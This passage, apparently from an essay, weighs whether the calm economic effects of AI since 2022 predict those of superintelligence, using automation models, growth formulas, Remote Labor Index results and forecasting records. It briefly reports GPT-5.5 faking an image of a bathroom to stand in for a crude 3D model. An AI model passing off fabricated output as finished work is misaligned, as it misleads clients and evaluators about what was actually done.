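| 9 | 90% | 10 times | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | No worker needed | | 0 |

AI improves at the same pace throughout, yet the worker's output grows by 11% in the first year and doubles in the ninth.

Jobs need not follow the same curve. If customers want a fixed amount of the product, a firm of 100 people needs ten fewer workers each year, which is a steady and visible decline. But the product also gets cheaper, and customers may buy more of it. If they buy enough more to keep their total spending the same, the firm employs 100 people for nine years and nobody in the tenth. A workforce survey in any of the first nine years would show no job losses. Stable employment in the early years is therefore least informative in the occupations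 where demand is growing fastest.

In 1973, The New York Times suggested that cash machines might replace three-quarters of bank tellers, according to Arpitrage's *AI*, a set of course notes from New York University. Instead, cash machines made branches cheaper to run, banks used tellers for more valuable services, and the number of tellers grew. Teller jobs suffered much more a generation later, after the iPhone appeared.

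The arithmetic assumes that the worker spends no time on AI's share of the job. If checking AI's work takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, output per worker reaches only 5.3 times its old level when AI does 90% of the job, and ten times when AI does all of it. The last row of the table then no longer applies, because someone still has to do the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing it, so much of their disagreement with the threshold argument is about whether AI will ever be reliable enough to go unchecked.

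### One weak task can spoil the job

AI can rarely take over a job one task at a time, because the tasks usually depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of every task multiplies the quality of the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

A hypothetical consultant's reports depend on research, analysis and writing, and the consultant does each of them 90% as well as it could be done. Multiplied together, they give a report of 73% quality. If AI does the writing, the consultant has more time for research and analysis and can raise both to 95%. The report then comes out at 72% if the AI writes at 80%, so the consultant keeps doing the writing, but at 74% if the AI writes at 82%, so the consultant hands it over. A two-point improvement in the AI is therefore enough to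 shift one of the three tasks to it all at once.

Gans and Goldfarb derive this result in general form. Even when AI improves smoothly, firms adopt it in jumps, sometimes for several tasks at once. They also find that workers' income can rise while AI does part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that standard measures of AI exposure will overstate job losses where tasks depend on one another in this way.

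Their model gives a good explanation of why experienced workers exposed to AI have done well so far, but it assumes that they still have tasks to concentrate on. If the threshold argument is right, that assumption will fail. Rising pay in a half-automated occupation is consistent with both safety and a later collapse, so workers can't use it to predict which to expect.

### The economy's weak links

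In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to whole economies. He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what the computer should calculate. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and argues that growth will speed up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

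*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a formula for this idea. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy and nothing else changes, output rises to (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, the tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1−*s*), the same as for the single worker.

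Software is about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at a σ of 0.5, and by less than 1% at the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, roughly everything that can be done remotely at a computer. That work is a third of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth at a σ of 0.3. At 0.75 it would more than triple GDP, so the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure precisely for tasks AI has yet to take over.

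This calculation also assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equations would give a rise of nearly half. Office workers would need years to become electricians or nurses, so the actual gain would probably fall between the two estimates.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace they have across American business over the past 70 years. In another, everything improves as fast as the computer industry did.

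| | AI continues past trends | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in the simulation | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

No real economy can have infinite income. The figure means that growth has become too fast for the model to describe.

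Within each version, the economists vary how much work machines can eventually do. In one case machines take over every task, in another 3% of tasks always need a person, and in the middle case the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI continues past trends, these futures are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years", although one ends in explosive growth and another in growth of about 0.5% a year. Someone could watch that economy closely for a lifetime without learning which future was coming, which is a serious problem for drawing conclusions from four years of calm.

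The same model supports those who expect a slow transition, since even its fast version takes about forty years to remove the last weak links. The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% a year. American output per hour grew at half that rate in the latest year, so the economy does not yet seem to be on the fast path.

Several of the assumptions push the forecast towards slower growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection, and they had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), objects that automation will arrive earlier than the two economists are willing to imagine, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk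 past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links.

The claim that the arrival of superintelligence will resemble the first years of AI depends on people still doing some essential tasks. Output has grown slowly while AI did parts of jobs because the remaining tasks were weak links that limited the whole process. Weak links will keep limiting growth under superintelligence only if there are still essential tasks that AI can't do or that people won't let it do.

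Jones also warns that even if weak links remain and slow the benefits of AI, they may speed up the harm, because an attacker has to break only one. His example is someone who uses AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The surge of data breaches in Japan is a small example of harm arriving faster than productivity gains.

### How close AI is to whole projects

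*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can finish an entire piece of paid work. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through freelance websites, including architectural plans, product designs, advertisements, games and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An AI agent receives the same brief and files as a freelancer. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found corrupted files, childlike drawings, and an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

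The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of its test projects successfully in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for the model the company released that November. In thirteen months, the best agent's success rate had risen from one project in forty to about two in five.

Some of the increase up to July came from giving the agents more resources. The first tests allowed at most $30 of computing per project. By July each agent had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. The autumn jump seems to come more from the model, because the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored only 17.9% in the same Anthropic table.

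AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer, at least among the models tested by July, so the share of projects it could finish is a reasonable stand-in for the share of hours. On that basis, a freelancer who gave AI every project it could finish could have taken on 1.03 times as much work in October 2025 and 1.7 times as much in November 2026. If the share of projects rose by the same amount again, the figure would be about five.

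In practice the freelancer wouldn't know in advance which projects AI could finish. Evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, but they could compare it with a finished professional version, which a client wouldn't have. AI is still a poor substitute for those evaluators, so for now people do the checking. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model it was meant to show was crude and misshapen.

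The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, managing a team, or doing anything physical. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such work. Even when the AI succeeded, a client might have saved little by switching, because the computing cost $150 and the typical project cost $200. Prices are falling, though, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per unit of text than Fable 5.1.

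Freelancing has not collapsed as AI has spread. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand is shifting and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from that message, and we can't learn from the size of AI projects what happened to people whose clients stopped hiring. Still, we would expect this pattern while AI does parts of the work and customers ask for more.

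### Slow organisations

The history of electricity supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that firms take decades to reorganise. But some of the delay comes from firms not knowing how to reorganise. Arpitrage describes an experiment in which Kim, Kim and Koning told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for it. If information alone can do that, an AI able to study a company and redesign its work, which electric motors could not do for factory owners in 1900, could remove much more of the delay.

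Slow firms may also lose out to new ones. According to research that Arpitrage summarises, companies that use AI from the start have fewer workers, especially at entry level, and fewer layers of management. An established insurer that puts off reorganising for ten years could be overtaken by a competitor that does it in two.

A cleverer AI would have less effect on delays that come from law or from customers' habits. Better legal software, for example, won't make courts schedule hearings sooner. So this source of calm would probably survive in part, especially in industries where new firms need a licence.

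### Models the public did not use

Surveys of people's experience with AI can only cover the AI that was available to them. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the model's distribution as strictly limited. The public got a related model, Fable 5, only in June.

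The public also got a restricted version. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but Fable limits what users can do. With Fable 5.2, many questions about biology and cybersecurity go automatically to weaker models, and only users Anthropic has verified can get fuller access. Only paying customers can use Fable 5.2, and most chatbot users don't pay.

The surveys therefore mostly reflect experience with far weaker systems than those of late 2026. Pew asked Americans about chatbots in February 2026, and Elon University did so in May. Every model tested on the Remote Labor Index that was available to the public before June finished fewer than one in ten projects. The survey answers are sound evidence about life with those models, but they would have been the same if a company had kept a much stronger model private.

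Restrictions on access probably helped keep these years calm, since for two months few people could use Mythos Preview to attack software. They can't be relied on to do the same for superintelligence. A company that holds back its best model delays the model's effects on the public, but people then face a larger improvement all at once when it comes out. Meanwhile, the company can keep using the model for its own research, as the fictional company in *AI 2027* does. Whether companies hold back at all depends on their competitors and on governments, and four years of experience are little guide to what either would do with a superintelligence at stake.

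### Time to adapt

Few people in the polls reported a shock, so most had little to adapt to. Getting used to a helpful chatbot is much easier than getting used to losing an occupation. Altman's example of the industrial revolution is less reassuring than it sounds, since Arpitrage notes that British output per person rose from 1790 to 1840 while real wages stayed flat. Those 50 years could span a worker's whole career.

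In the past, people displaced by machines found new work partly because each machine did only one kind of task. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of human calculators, the clerks who did arithmetic. When electronic calculators replaced them, they could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. An AI with general skills might learn the new job as quickly as the displaced worker does. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) treats this as a race between AI's growing abilities and the growing range of things that people do comparatively well.

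People could still have work even if AI were better at everything. If computing power were scarce, it would make sense to use it where it is most valuable and leave other tasks to people. But their wages might be too low to live on, and would tend to fall as computing became cheaper.

Adaptation therefore needs time between changes and somewhere for people to go. People had both in the early years, so while Altman may be right that they are resilient, the period since 2022 has barely tested this.

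### Why much of the calm could last

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, explains why a very capable AI might still change the world slowly. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop, because engineers had to learn from real roads. Most important work is more like driving than chess. Medical researchers have to wait for patients to get better or worse, and societies won't let even a very clever experimenter run rapid experiments on economic policy.

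Test results can also mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the American company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After a few failures like that, even a superintelligent tool would have to earn doctors' trust, which would be hard if nobody could follow its reasoning.

Physical work is another limit, because even a superintelligence would need robots or people to repair a roof. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and helping an old person with dementia through a confused night. Robots may shorten the list. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 succeeds at 64.9% of a set of simulated robot tasks, up from 27.6% for the previous version, although real kitchens are much messier than simulated ones.

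The most durable limits on which jobs AI takes come from people's preference for humans in some roles, which could persist even if AI became better than everyone at them. People watch professional sport because people play it, and many countries would refuse to let a machine sit as a judge even if its rulings were better.

This reply is persuasive about how fast output can grow and how long some jobs will last. It is less persuasive about whether the transition will feel ordinary, because the protections are uneven. Law, trust or the need for physical work protects judges, nurses and electricians. Translators, illustrators and many junior analysts have none of these protections, and customers can replace them without anyone's permission. Law and trust also do little to restrain criminals.

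*Second Thoughts* concludes that the whole case rests on a prediction that AI won't quickly become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on a choice to keep people in control when it would be faster and cheaper not to. Four calm years offer some support for the prediction but less for the choice, because people have given up little by keeping control of systems that still make frequent mistakes.

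### What forecasters got wrong

Expert forecasts might be a better guide to superintelligence than the early years, and some can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest held in the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of their forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

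The institute's later panel made a similar mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened within a year. The experts also expected much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warned of imminent superintelligence, and they disagreed widely with one another.

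Predictions of social effects, by contrast, have mostly overestimated change. Altman expected disruption soon after GPT-4 and didn't see it, and in every country that can be compared, fewer people reported profound change by 2026 than had expected it in 2023. Few expert forecasts of social effects have come due. The panel expects AI to assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate of 6.3% in May 2026 is compatible with that forecast.

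So far, these errors fit a pattern in which AI's abilities arrive sooner than experts expect and its effects arrive later than everyone else expects. But the record on effects comes entirely from years when AI did parts of jobs. Applying the pattern to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence will resemble earlier AI, which is uncertain.

AI may soon help make these forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would match the best human forecasters in about six months. If AI stops at that level, that will be good evidence for the limits on intelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If AI becomes much better than the best humans, they will lose one of their main reasons for doubting the power of superintelligence.

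### Where the resemblance could break

The years since 2022 are good evidence about AI that does parts of jobs and needs people to check its work. On present evidence, much of the economy could use AI this way for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations are reasonable for as long as it does. These years don't show what happens when people stop checking the work, and in two of the models that economists use to explain the calm, it can end abruptly.

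Researchers could get an answer from freelance work long before superintelligence exists. If AI passes on 90% of the index's projects in some category, such as logo design or audio editing, they can check whether clients still pay people for that work a year later. If clients do, trust, taste and habit protect workers even from an AI that can do the whole job, and the calm of the early years becomes a much better guide. If spending on people holds up until AI reaches about that level and then collapses, that will be the first clear case supporting the threshold argument, and a steady market in other occupations will no longer be reassuring.
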